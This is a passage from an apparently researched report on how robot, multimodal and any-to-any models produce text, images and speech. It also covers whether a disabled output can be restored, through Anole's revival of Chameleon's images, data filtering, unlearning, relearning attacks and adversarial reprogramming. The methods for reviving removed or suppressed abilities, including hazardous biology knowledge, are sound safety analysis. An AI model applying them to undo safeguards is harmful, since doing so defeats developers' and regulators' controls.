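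Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip, released in June 2026, is also built from a model that writes text, the four-billion-weight Qwen3.5-4B. Zawya's *Entering the physical AI era*, a company announcement, ranks Qwen-RobotManip first on RoboChallenge, a benchmark that uses real robots. As the NEO-VLA comparison shows, we can't tell from its origin alone whether Qwen-RobotManip can still write text.

| Model | How it produces motion | Does it still emit text? |
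| --- | --- | --- |
| RT-2 (2023) | number tokens or overwritten text tokens | yes, outside robot tasks |
| OpenVLA (2024) | overwritten text tokens | word tokens remain, but the ability to write may not |
| DM0 (2026) | separate action expert | yes, in one of its two modes |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 (2026) | separate action generator | probably |
| NEO-VLA (2026) | separate action expert | depends on the fine-tuning data |
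| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (2026) | calls other models | yes, and nothing else |

Text can also pass between the parts of a robot system without reaching anyone outside. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes Hi Robot, in which one model writes the next subtask in plain language and a version of π0 carries it out. The survey calls such messages "action tokens" and lists eight types, including language descriptions and code. A developer using the term this way could truthfully say that a model emits only action tokens even if it writes English sentences and computer programs.

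### When the actions are keystrokes

A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer by looking at the screen and then clicking or typing. Some of these agents output their actions as text. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists computer use among ER 2's supported features, but ER 2 outputs only text, so another program has to turn its commands into clicks and key presses.

Suppose a company builds an agent that works the other way round. Its output head has 100 rows, one for each key on a keyboard, and none of them stands for a word. The agent opens an email and presses H, E, L, L and O. By continuing to press keys, it can write anything a person can type.

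A language model can use single characters as its tokens, so its output head could have the same 100 rows as the company's model. The two networks could even have identical weights. One output decoder would write token 8 to a text file as the letter H, and the other would send it to the computer as a press of the H key. The company might argue that key presses are actions because their effect depends on what is on the screen. In many games, for example, W makes a character walk forward, and Ctrl+S saves a file. That is true, but Gato's tokens also mean different things in a chat and in a game.

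A keystroke can therefore be both an action and a piece of language, but the vocabulary reading requires each token to be classed as one or the other. If keys count as language, the rule covers an agent that has only learned to play games with W, A, S and D, and that would type something like "wwwaawd" in a text editor. If keys count as actions, the email writer qualifies for an exemption. The European Commission's examples don't resolve this, since they treat a model for video games as having no language output and don't address the possibility that its controls are letters.

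The interface reading works better if text that appears in any program counts as output to users, because an inspector could then look at what the agent types. But an agent that enters a stored password or picks a file name also produces text on the screen, so the inspector would still have to judge whether the agent composes anything. The competence reading separates the email writer from the game player directly, because only the email writer can produce sentences that fit the situation.

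Taking away the letter keys wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent with only a mouse can click the letters of an on-screen keyboard, and a robot arm can press the keys of a real one. OpenVLA produces about six actions per second, so if each key took 12 actions, an arm it controlled would take nearly 17 minutes to type a 500-character message. The network would also have to spell and hit the right keys, which one trained only to move boxes could not do.

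The warehouse company could run into this without trying to evade anything. A controller that moves boxes may also need to update the stock records, and the simplest way to connect it to an old inventory program is to let it use the keyboard. The company could then accurately list arm movements and key presses as the controller's only outputs, even while the controller typed emails to suppliers.

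## How do any-to-any models produce text, images and sound from one network?

An any-to-any model accepts several modalities and can generate several. Some models produce robot actions, pictures and speech by picking one token after another from a single numbered list. OpenVLA uses seven tokens for one robot action, while a picture can take a thousand and a minute of speech more than two thousand. Developers have built any-to-any models in at least four ways. In some, an output type is a range of token numbers. In others, it is a separate output head or a removable second network. The difference affects what it means to say that a model lacks an output type.

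### How a picture becomes tokens

Gato could not generate images, partly because its image patches had no token numbers. An image tokenizer provides them. Its encoder, a small network, divides the picture into a grid and describes each cell with a vector (a list of numbers). The tokenizer then finds the nearest vector in its codebook, a numbered list of vectors learned in training, and passes only that entry's number to the main network. A decoder turns these numbers back into a picture by looking up their vectors and rebuilding the pixels.

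In the notation of *Multimodal Dialogue Response Generation* (2021), slightly simplified, the code for one cell is

code = arg minₖ ‖ẑ − zₖ‖

where ẑ is the encoder's vector, zₖ is entry k of the codebook, and the bars stand for the distance between the two. Suppose the codebook has four entries: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with the numbers 0 to 3. If the encoder describes a patch of sky as (0.9, 0.2), the nearest entry is number 1, at a distance of 0.22. The next nearest is number 3, at 0.81. The patch becomes code 1, and the decoder later works from (1, 0). The small difference between the two vectors is gone for good.

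Real codebooks are much larger. Meta's Chameleon (2024) was an early model designed to emit both words and pictures as tokens. Its tokenizer takes pictures of 512 × 512 pixels and has a codebook of 8,192 entries, according to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024). A more recent example is Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Its tokenizer has 131,072 entries and assigns one code to every block of 16 × 16 pixels, so a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 32 × 32 codes, or 1,024 tokens (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

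Each of these codes carries 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. The whole picture fits into about 2.2 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes for the raw pixels. The decoder has to fill in the missing detail from what it learned about pictures in general.

Smaller blocks preserve more detail but require more tokens. Apertus borrowed its tokenizer from Emu3.5, a model that generates text and images. The tokenizer of the earlier Emu3 used blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. Xu and colleagues compared the two tokenizers on 350 pictures. Emu3 needed an average of 8,372 tokens per picture and Emu3.5 needed 2,080, but the squared error in the rebuilt pixels was roughly 1.8 times as large with Emu3.5. The errors were worst in fine detail, including lettering.

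### How sound becomes tokens

A sound tokenizer works the same way but divides time instead of space. The one in Apertus takes 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second and produces one token for every 600 of them, so a second of sound becomes 40 tokens, drawn from a codebook of 4,096. At 150 words per minute, speech takes 16 tokens per word, compared with one or two for written text.

Other sound tokenizers use a stack of codebooks. The first code gives a rough version of a short slice of sound, and each later code encodes the error that remains. This captures more detail but produces several codes for the same moment. A model that emits one token at a time then has to interleave them. Xu and colleagues chose a single codebook mainly to avoid this.

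### One list for everything

Once pictures and sounds have token numbers, a developer can add them to the end of a language model's vocabulary. Apertus 1.5 has 266,440 tokens. If we count from zero, they fall into these blocks:

| Token numbers | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 131,071 | pieces of text |
| 131,072 to 131,271 | reserved places, some of them for markers |
| 131,272 to 262,343 | image codes |
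| 262,344 to 266,439 | sound codes |

The markers show where a picture or sound begins and ends. In Apertus, a picture starts with an opening marker and its dimensions, has a marker after every row of codes, and ends with a closing marker. The network needs no special parts for images. Xu and colleagues write that a tokenized picture is, to the model, "a text document in a language it has not seen before".

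This design is a form of early fusion, in which one shared network processes all modalities from its first layer. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers still use late fusion, in which they train a language model and an image encoder separately and connect them afterwards. Early fusion doesn't require image tokens. Wu and colleagues' models read image patches directly as lists of numbers, as Gato did.

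Early fusion also doesn't determine what a model outputs. Apertus reads images and sound but answers only in text. In the first stage of the added training, its developers trained it to predict tokens of every type, and in the later stages only text. Before release, they cut the 135,368 rows for images, sound and reserved tokens from the output head, but kept the corresponding rows in the table that turns incoming tokens into embeddings. The developers could therefore correctly give an inspector either the input list or the output list as "the vocabulary" of Apertus, although the input list is about twice as long.

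### A mixed answer, token by token

AR-Omni, from January 2026, generates text, images and speech with one network of seven billion weights. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AR-Omni*, define its vocabulary as the union of three smaller ones:

V = V_text ∪ V_speech ∪ V_image

Any-to-any models add markers to show where speech and images begin and end, and where the user's input and the model's answer end. In one of AR-Omni's tasks, a user describes a picture aloud, and the model transcribes the description and then generates the picture.

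Suppose the user says "a red boat". To keep the example small, let words have the numbers 0 to 999, image codes 1,000 to 1,999, speech codes 2,000 to 2,999 and markers 3,000 upwards, and let a picture consist of just four codes. One second of speech enters the network as 40 speech codes between two markers. After the marker that ends the input, the network emits:

| Step | Token | Meaning | What the output decoder does |
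| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 | "a" | writes it on the screen |
| 2 | 305 | "red" | writes it on the screen |
| 3 | 842 | "boat" | writes it on the screen |
| 4 | 3,000 | image opens | starts to collect codes |
| 5 to 8 | 1,216; 1,216; 1,734; 1,081 | four cells of the picture | stores them |
| 9 | 3,001 | image closes | rebuilds the pixels and shows the picture |
| 10 | 3,005 | answer ends | stops |

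At every step, the output head scores every entry in the list. At step 4 the network could have continued with another word, but its training examples made the opening marker much more probable after a complete description. From step 5 on, each image code depends on everything before it, including the word "red" and the part of the picture already drawn.

The head itself can output token 842, "boat", at step 6, in the middle of the picture. Training makes this unlikely, and an output mask that allows only image codes between the two markers would make it impossible. If AR-Omni answered in speech, steps 5 to 8 would be speech codes between the other pair of markers.

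The rule for picking tokens also changes with the task. AR-Omni always takes the most probable token when it transcribes or reads aloud, where there is one right answer, and samples tokens at random when it makes a picture.

Putting everything in one list creates a problem in training, because a picture or a sound clip contributes far more tokens than the sentence that describes it. To keep those tokens from outweighing the text, Cheng and colleagues' AR-Omni gives the text of a transcript or caption a larger weight in the loss than other tokens, whereas Gato's mask allowed only weights of 0 or 1. In a transcription test after 40,000 training steps, a version that lacked these weights and two other adjustments got 23% of words wrong, compared with 15% for the full version. The weaker version's training later became unstable.

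Chameleon and Emu3 also have one head over a joint vocabulary. *Emu3* (2024) aims to show that next-token prediction alone is enough to generate text, images and video. Its successor, Emu3.5, was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of mixed data. *Emu3.5* (2025) also describes an adaptation that makes the model up to 20 times faster by letting it generate tokens in parallel instead of strictly in order. So even in this family, generating tokens one at a time is a choice about how to run the model.

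### Writing in tokens and drawing by denoising

In the second design, text still comes from a vocabulary but images don't. *JUICE* (2026) classifies Transfusion, which gave this design its name, as combining next-token prediction for text with diffusion for images. Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models of this type from scratch at Meta and New York University. They used flow matching, as many action experts do, but with numbers that describe an image. For a real image z₀, noise ε and a proportion t between 0 and 1, the mixture zₜ and the direction v that the network learns to predict are:

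zₜ = (1 − t)·ε + t·z₀

v = z₀ − ε

Suppose one number has an image value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Following that direction for the remaining 0.75 of the way gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the image value. To generate an image, the network takes 25 smaller steps, updating all the numbers at once in each step. A separate decoder then turns the result into pixels.

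A network like this has two output heads. One is an ordinary head that scores text tokens, and the other has no vocabulary and produces directions for adjusting the numbers that represent an image. Text and images share the attention layers, which collect information from other positions in the sequence. But Tong and colleagues found that both improved when each had its own feed-forward layers, which process one position at a time.

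They then replaced these with 256 small "experts" in each layer and let the network learn which ones to use for each token. Most experts specialised in text, though later layers had more that handled images or both modalities. The network used nearly the same experts to interpret images as to generate them. An engineer who wanted to remove language from this network could find parts that mostly process text, but those parts are not cleanly separated from the rest.

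BAGEL, a seven-billion-parameter model that reads and generates both text and images, also combines the two methods. *MODUS* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2026) extends it to 15 modalities, divided into two groups, each with its own expert. The first expert emits tokens for text, the coordinates of objects in a picture and compressed descriptions of what an image contains. The second uses flow matching to produce photographs, depth maps, edge maps and other outputs laid out like a picture.

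The second expert makes all its kinds of picture through the same output, and only the instruction determines which kind it makes. Ye and colleagues found that, with a common way of choosing t in training, the model often confused its outputs, for example by drawing a map of surface directions when asked for depth. They traced the problem to the first few denoising steps, which usually determine the kind of picture, and fixed it by giving those steps more weight in training. Depth maps are one of MODUS's output types, but they have no token numbers, head or module of their own, so no part of the network can be deleted to remove depth maps alone.

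Ye and colleagues say that MODUS has no modality-specific heads or losses, which is true in that they don't add a new one for each of the 15 modalities. The model does have two experts and two kinds of loss, and text always goes through the expert with a vocabulary. That expert also processes part of the information about any picture the model receives, so removing it would impair more than the model's ability to write.

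### Language models with a voice or a paintbrush attached

The third design keeps text in the main network and hands speech to a second one. Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models have a Thinker, which reads text, images, sound and video and writes text, and a Talker, which produces speech. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the process:

1. The Thinker writes its answer in text tokens, from a vocabulary of about 250,000.
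2. The Talker receives this text as the Thinker produces it, along with the earlier conversation and the Thinker's internal representation of any images or sounds. It emits the first speech code for each slice of sound.
3. A small extra module predicts the remaining codes for that slice, from the other codebooks in the stack.
4. A renderer turns the codes into a sound wave.

The smaller of the two versions can deliver its first sound to the user about a quarter of a second after a spoken question. The Talker produces the right words because text and speech tokens alternate in its input stream, at a rate that adapts to the language.

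The Thinker can generate text without the Talker, but the Talker needs the Thinker's text to produce speech. A company could deliver only the audio and say that its product never displays a word, even though the model would have generated every spoken answer as text first.

NExT-GPT applies the same idea to other outputs. As Cheng and colleagues describe, it uses adapters to connect a language model to separate diffusion models, which generate the outputs. Ye and colleagues criticise this approach because it uses language as the intermediary between all inputs and outputs. To turn a depth map into a photograph, such a system would effectively describe the map in words and then generate the photograph from that description, which loses most of the spatial detail.

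Some models fall between the first design and the last. AnyGPT and MIO emit image tokens from a joint vocabulary, but a diffusion model with about 900 million weights then produces the picture from them. AnyGPT's image tokens are closer to a request for a picture than to a compressed picture. By comparison, AR-Omni's image decoder has 41 million weights, about 0.6% as many as its main network.

| Design | What text output is | What the other outputs are |
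| --- | --- | --- |
| One head over a joint vocabulary (Chameleon, Emu3, AR-Omni) | a range of token numbers | other ranges in the same list |
| Text tokens and denoised images in one network (Transfusion, BAGEL, MODUS) | a head with a vocabulary | a second output without one, plus a pixel decoder |
| Language model with a speech module (Qwen-Omni) | the language model's own head | a detachable network that depends on the text |
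| Language model with attached generators (NExT-GPT) | the language model's own head | detachable generators |

The vocabulary reading of "cannot output language" fits the first design best, since an inspector can look up which rows stand for text. But deleting those rows would leave AR-Omni's speech codes in place. In the last two designs, the voice and picture generators are easy to detach, but everything else depends on the language component. To qualify for an exemption, a developer would have to remove that component or keep it and hide its output.

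### Designs that blur the table

A vocabulary isn't strictly necessary for text either. *JUICE* describes a model that represents both text and images as continuous vectors, one for each token, and generates them together. A small decoder then converts the text vectors into words. Much like a robot's action expert, the main network has an output head with no vocabulary, yet it composes sentences. If the company shipped the main network without the decoder, the vocabulary claim would be true of everything it shipped.

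D-DiT and Muddit, two other models in the same classification, build on pretrained image generators and also produce text. Both generate text by masked diffusion, in which the network starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. A developer can therefore use an image generator as the starting point for a model that writes, though how much text the model needs to see before it writes well is a separate question. Under a rule based on language output, the original image generator might be exempt.

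### Which current systems generate several outputs natively?

When a chatbot returns a picture, its own network may have generated it, or the chatbot may have sent a written request to a second model. Users often can't tell which happened because the interface looks the same either way, so the answer has to come from the developer's technical documents.

Alibaba's latest model of this type, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, keeps the division into Thinker and Talker, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (September 2026). It answers in text or speech, and the Talker can speak 29 languages and seven Chinese dialects. The Qwen Team also promotes the model for making music videos and films, but it lists no image or video output, so the pictures presumably come from other tools that the model operates.

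| Model | Text | Images | Speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emu3.5 (2025) | native | native | none described |
| AR-Omni (2026) | native | native | native |
| MODUS (2026) | native | native, through a second expert | none |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash (2026) | native | presumably from other tools | separate Talker |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | native | none | none |

The first three are research models. To settle the question for the flagship assistants of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, an inspector would need the kind of architectural description that the Qwen Team has published, because a product demonstration would not be enough.

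### How good are the outputs?

A single head can produce all three types, but not equally well. On a standard captioning test, which measures how closely a model's descriptions match those written by people, AR-Omni scores 57. Chameleon scores 14, and Anole, the model Cheng and colleagues started from, scores 15. AnyGPT and MIO, which use an external diffusion model to generate images, score 108 and 120.

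AR-Omni's speech is its best output. When it reads a text aloud, a speech recogniser gets 6.5% of the words wrong, compared with 8.5% for AnyGPT, 12% for MIO and 1.9% for recordings of real people. It starts speaking after about 0.15 seconds, while AnyGPT takes 6.6 seconds. It is weaker at transcribing speech, getting 9.4% of words wrong, compared with 2.7% for Whisper, a specialised model from OpenAI.

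For images, Cheng and colleagues report a score of 0.24 for AR-Omni and 0.64 to 0.67 for models with a diffusion decoder. The score is meant to measure how well a picture matches its caption, using OpenAI's CLIP model. The gap is probably exaggerated, because CLIP rarely gives even a well-matched picture and caption much more than 0.3. The higher figures were probably calculated another way, perhaps by comparing generated pictures with real ones. The comparison with Anole, which scored 0.27, is more reliable and suggests that adding speech made the model slightly worse at generating images. Cheng and colleagues do agree that diffusion still makes better pictures.

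### Does learning to draw make a model worse at writing?

The experiments suggest that training a model on images usually does little damage to its language ability, as long as it is also trained on plenty of text. An image-generating model could therefore still contain a capable hidden language model.

Tong and colleagues ran the cleanest test of a model that generates both text and images. They trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus about as many tokens of images and video. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On ordinary web text, the model that also learned from video did slightly better than the text-only model. Adding captioned images made the results slightly worse, which Tong and colleagues suspect is because captions differ in style from other web text. On a collection of notes that was less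 similar to the training text, all the mixed models did worse than the text-only model, by a slightly larger margin.

Wu and colleagues found that models trained on both text and images got similar average scores on 16 language tests to models trained on the same amount of text alone. To predict text as well as a text-only model, a mixed model needed 4.7% more total computation if its training included one image token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9% more if it included three. The extra tokens alone would have added 10% and 30%, so the image data seems to have replaced a little of the text. These models take in images but don't generate them, and a model that does both might need more computation.

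The results are worse when developers add images to a finished language model. In the *Apertus 1.5* report, Xu and colleagues cite earlier researchers whose language model forgot much of its language ability, and who kept at least 70% text in the training mix to limit the loss. The report also summarises an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, which learned first to predict image tokens and then to connect pictures with captions, with only 10% text in each batch. With the largest amounts of image training, the model's scores on text tests fell and never fully recovered.

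Xu and colleagues used a much higher proportion of text for Apertus itself, between 41% and 75% in each main stage, and the finished models beat their predecessors on nearly every test. But the new models also trained on trillions more tokens, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports an experiment that continued training Qwen3, a language model, with different image tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer could also affect how well the model predicted text, because the same weights had to predict the image codes. The Qwen-Omni line doesn't predict image codes, and its developer, the Qwen Team, claims that the April model matches text and vision models of the same size.

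In the other direction, training on text clearly improves image generation. When Tong and colleagues kept the amount of image data fixed and added text, the model generated better images, probably because it understood the prompts better. Developers of image generators, like developers of robots, therefore have a reason to keep text in the training data.

Tong and colleagues also trained a version to predict what a moving robot's camera would see next. It takes four frames and a movement written as text, and returns a picture. The movements in its navigation data were given as numbers, but the model could also follow the instruction "get out of the shadow!" A company could sell this model as a simulator that outputs only pictures, even though its network had learned to predict text.

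## Can an output type be removed from a model, and can it be put back?

A company that wants to turn a network that can write into a picture-only simulator can block text tokens whenever the model runs, delete their rows from the output head, or train a new network that never learns to predict text. Users get no text in any of these cases, but the methods differ in how much of the ability to write stays in the network and how much work it would take to restore it.

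### Masking, deleting and never learning

An output mask gives each token i a factor aᵢ, which is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden:

pᵢ = aᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ aⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network still computes a score for every token, but forbidden tokens get a probability of zero and the probabilities of the others rise in proportion. RT-2 restricts its output this way during robot tasks.

If the company deletes the word rows instead, the sum runs only over the set K of tokens that remain:

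pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ∈K exp(zⱼ)

Masking words and deleting them give exactly the same output probabilities, so nobody could tell which was done by looking at the output. In the toy model from the first section, the arm would swing left just as often either way. After masking, the words' scores still exist inside the network, and anyone who can run it can read them. Deletion removes those scores but leaves the internal state that used to produce "is". Apertus 1.5's developers made this kind of deletion when they cut the image and sound rows from its output head.

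To see why a network that never learned to predict words is different, we need to look at how training changes the output head. The loss at each position is −ln p for the correct token, and its slope with respect to row wᵢ of the head is

∂Loss/∂wᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) · h

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves each row a small step against this slope. The correct token's row moves towards h, and every other row moves away from it. If a word is never the correct token, its row only ever moves away, and its score sinks.

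Training also adjusts the rest of the network so that h lines up with the row of the correct token. If the correct token is never a word, training doesn't push the network to predict the next word, or to develop a state that means "is". If word rows were added later, h would then contain no useful information for choosing among them. Gato is in this position with pictures, and RoboCat with text.

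| Why no words come out | What stays in the network | What it takes to get words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output mask | everything, including the words' scores | a change of settings |
| Deleted rows | the internal states that led to words | copied or retrained rows |
| Never trained to predict words | at most what it learned from reading them | training much of the network |

The last row of the table covers a wide range. A robot controller that reads English instructions has to learn something about English to follow them, even if it never writes English. It would probably need less training to learn to write than a controller trained without any text.

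### How Anole restored Chameleon's pictures

The best-known case of an output type that came back is image generation in Meta's Chameleon. Meta designed the model to generate both text and images, but Meta (2024) announced in June that the public versions, with 7 billion and 34 billion weights, would take in both and output only text. Meta had tuned these versions for safety but thought risks remained, so it did not release the image generation model.

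An inspector who relied on the official descriptions would have classified Chameleon as a model without image output. Meta's download page for the smaller model, *chameleon-7b*, is labeled "Image-Text-to-Text". Hugging Face's documentation page, *Chameleon*, describes text responses and states that the image generation module "is not released yet".

A month later, *ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) described a way to make Chameleon generate images. The researchers froze most of the seven-billion-parameter model and retrained only the part of the output head that scores image tokens. Training used 5,859 images and took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips. The resulting model, Anole, can write a recipe with an illustration for each step.

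Chern and colleagues report that they trained fewer than 40 million weights, which fits the model's dimensions. Chameleon has 8,192 image tokens, and the internal state of the smaller model has 4,096 numbers, so the image rows contain

8,192 × 4,096 = 33,554,432 weights,

or about half of one percent of the model. The amount of training was also tiny. At 1,024 tokens per picture, the network saw about 6 million image tokens if it went through the data once. Even if all eight chips had run at their maximum speed for the full half hour, they would have performed about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the 10²² FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

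Chern and colleagues evaluated Anole's pictures only by showing examples, which they presumably selected. The caption-matching test in the previous section provides better evidence. Anole did slightly better on it than AR-Omni, the model built on Anole. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) also uses Anole as the base for a system that draws pictures as intermediate steps while it reasons about a problem, so the restored ability was good enough for other researchers to build on.

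What Meta did to the image output is less clear. The programmers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, used an output mask, listed as "suppress image token output" in the change log of *llama : add support for Chameleon (#8543)*. But if a mask had been the only obstacle, Chern and colleagues could have removed it without training. ICLR Blogposts' *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, a later account of the work on Anole, also reports that fine-tuning the output head activated image generation. The image rows in the public version may therefore have been missing or unusable, which would make this a case of deletion.

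In either case, the experiment shows that a model can keep a trained skill after the interface stops exposing it. A row of the output head only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it can't determine what an image should contain. The frozen network must already have computed what belonged in the next cell of the image, and the new rows only had to extract it from h.

Chameleon had learned to generate images before Meta disabled that ability, so the result from Chern and colleagues provides no evidence about how easily a model could gain a skill it was never trained in. A useful comparison would have been to retrain the output head of a network that had never learned to predict images. That network would very probably have produced poor images.

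Meta also relied on a legal barrier, the *Chameleon Research License* (2024), which users had to accept. It forbids them to "enable functionality disabled by Meta". That clause seems to cover work like Anole, but a licence can't physically stop anyone who has the weights.

### What if Meta had removed the text instead?

Chameleon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens. Without the 8,192 image tokens, 57,344 are left, nearly all of them for text. If Meta had removed these and kept the pictures, someone who wanted the text back would have had to replace

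57,344 × 4,096 = 234,881,024 weights,

or a little over 3% of the model. This figure is only a count of parameters. It isn't evidence that text would return as easily as pictures did, because Chern and colleagues never tried it.

Text may be harder to restore than image output. The 6 million image tokens gave each image row an average of about 730 examples. The same number of text tokens would give each text row about 105, and very unevenly, since common words would appear thousands of times and many rare word pieces not at all. Mistakes also matter more in text, because one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas one wrong image code makes a small blemish.

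Other factors may make text output easier to restore. Text for retraining is free and plentiful, and if a model still reads text and uses one embedding table for both input and output, an engineer can copy the missing output rows back from the input side.

### Leaving the data out

A developer can try to prevent a skill from forming. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge about biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data. For some of the models, they removed documents on dangerous biology from that data.

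The filter first searched every document for blocklisted terms, such as the names of pathogens. It approved the roughly nine in ten documents that contained fewer than two of these terms and flagged the rest. In the milder version, a small language model then checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and let harmless ones back in. The stricter version dropped every flagged document. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

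The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They had to clean up the test first, because a model could get 46% of the multiple-choice questions right by picking the longest answer. They also used a harder version that never presents the options side by side, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

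O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This took about 10,000 training steps and 17 hours on two chips. Filtering still gave substantial protection. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a network's internal states whenever it processes harmful text, to an unfiltered model. That protection wore off much sooner. It failed quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, from which the filtered models learned nothing dangerous.

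This is good evidence that ignorance from the start lasts longer than suppression afterwards, but it has several limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of them. When the question came with a passage containing the answer, they did well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.
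- One attack, which altered the network's internal states instead of its weights, was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, though not on the harder version.
- The models handled only text, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge and not for general tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic.

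The attack was also small, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. The first section suggested a limit of 1% for modest further training, which would be 5.5 billion tokens, or 18 times as many as the attack used. Anyone able to run the attack could also run it for longer, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be the data. They point out that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

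That obstacle disappears if the missing skill is English, because anyone can download more English text than a model needs to become fluent. Someone adding language to a robot controller trained without it would have to pay for the computation but hardly anything for the data. However, the controller would have far more to learn than the biology models, which already knew how to read and reason and lacked only a small set of facts. Since the data is easier to get but there is more to learn, the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured can't be used as a numerical estimate for language.

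### Relearning after removal

In unlearning, researchers train a finished model further to try to remove an ability. Unlike deleting rows, this changes the network itself, so it might seem more thorough. They usually test the result with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the model a little and check whether the ability comes back.

Fine-tuning mostly restores what unlearning removes. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested a new method, K-FADE, alongside earlier ones on the same biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, nearly all of the lost performance had returned. With the earlier methods, training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore the original scores. K-FADE held up better against Wikipedia training, but not against training on related scientific papers. Its developers suggest that companies that keep control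 of the weights could reapply the unlearning update after every round of fine-tuning, but this doesn't help when anyone can download the model.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a recovery that took even less training. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method. The survey reports the conclusion that current methods mainly obscure knowledge rather than remove it, which is close to what Anole showed for pictures.

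Fine-tuning can bring back removed material even if the training data doesn't contain it or cover the same subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that examples with the same sentence structure but about different people or things brought back forgotten answers, while examples about the same people or things in another format did not. In an earlier benchmark, topic mattered most, so this is still in dispute. If the newer result holds, a customer who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose could revive a removed ability by accident.

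Some recent methods resist relearning better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents MCU, which targets the less prominent components of a network's internal states. On all three datasets tested, including the biology questions, models regained less accuracy when MCU was added to existing methods. A competing approach, meant to make the weights less sensitive to small changes, gave inconsistent results.

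*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) offers the most informative comparison because it includes a model trained without the material. The study made other models unlearn 10% of a dataset, fine-tuned them on a tenth of that portion, and measured how easily a short prompt could draw out the old answers. The model trained without the material scored low throughout, as the results of O'Brien and colleagues would suggest. Most of the unlearned models recovered more, but one stayed close to that model's level. It used an existing method, NPO, with updates that treat each table of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately.

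Removal after training can sometimes leave a model close to one that never learned the material, at least for a limited set of answers and against a small attack. Language is a much larger target than the narrow subjects these methods are meant to remove while leaving everything else intact. Researchers judge the methods partly by how well the model still writes. A company that wanted to unlearn language itself would have to remove the ability these researchers try to protect, while keeping the robot skills that may depend on it.

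### New meanings for old labels

So far, bringing an output back has meant changing the settings or the weights. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that a network can take on a new task without either change, if someone changes the input and reinterprets the output. The researchers got image classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them animals, to count squares without changing any weights.

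They placed a small picture with one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with a coloured pattern. They then assigned new meanings to the first ten categories, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. In their notation, slightly simplified, the complete system is

answer = h_g( f( h_f(x) ) )

where x is the small picture, h_f adds the border, f is the unchanged classifier and h_g translates the animal into a number. The only thing they trained was the border, which had about 264,000 adjustable values and was the same for every picture.

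All six classifiers counted correctly at least 97% of the time. With other borders, they recognised handwritten digits with 95% to 98% accuracy and sorted small photographs into ten new categories with 59% to 69% accuracy. They did just as well on the digits after the researchers scrambled the pixels, so the method didn't depend on any resemblance between the digits and ordinary photographs.

Success on the digit test usually depended on training. When Elsayed and colleagues repeated the test on six networks with random weights, five reached only 10% to 45% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. The sixth reached 93%, so training isn't always necessary. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other five lacked the ability or a suitable border was just harder to find.

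Later researchers used adversarial reprogramming to make image classifiers sort DNA sequences and identify the topic or sentiment of a text, according to *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022). When and why this works was still largely unknown. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) adds that the method can work for someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers, and that it can beat fine-tuning when there is little data.

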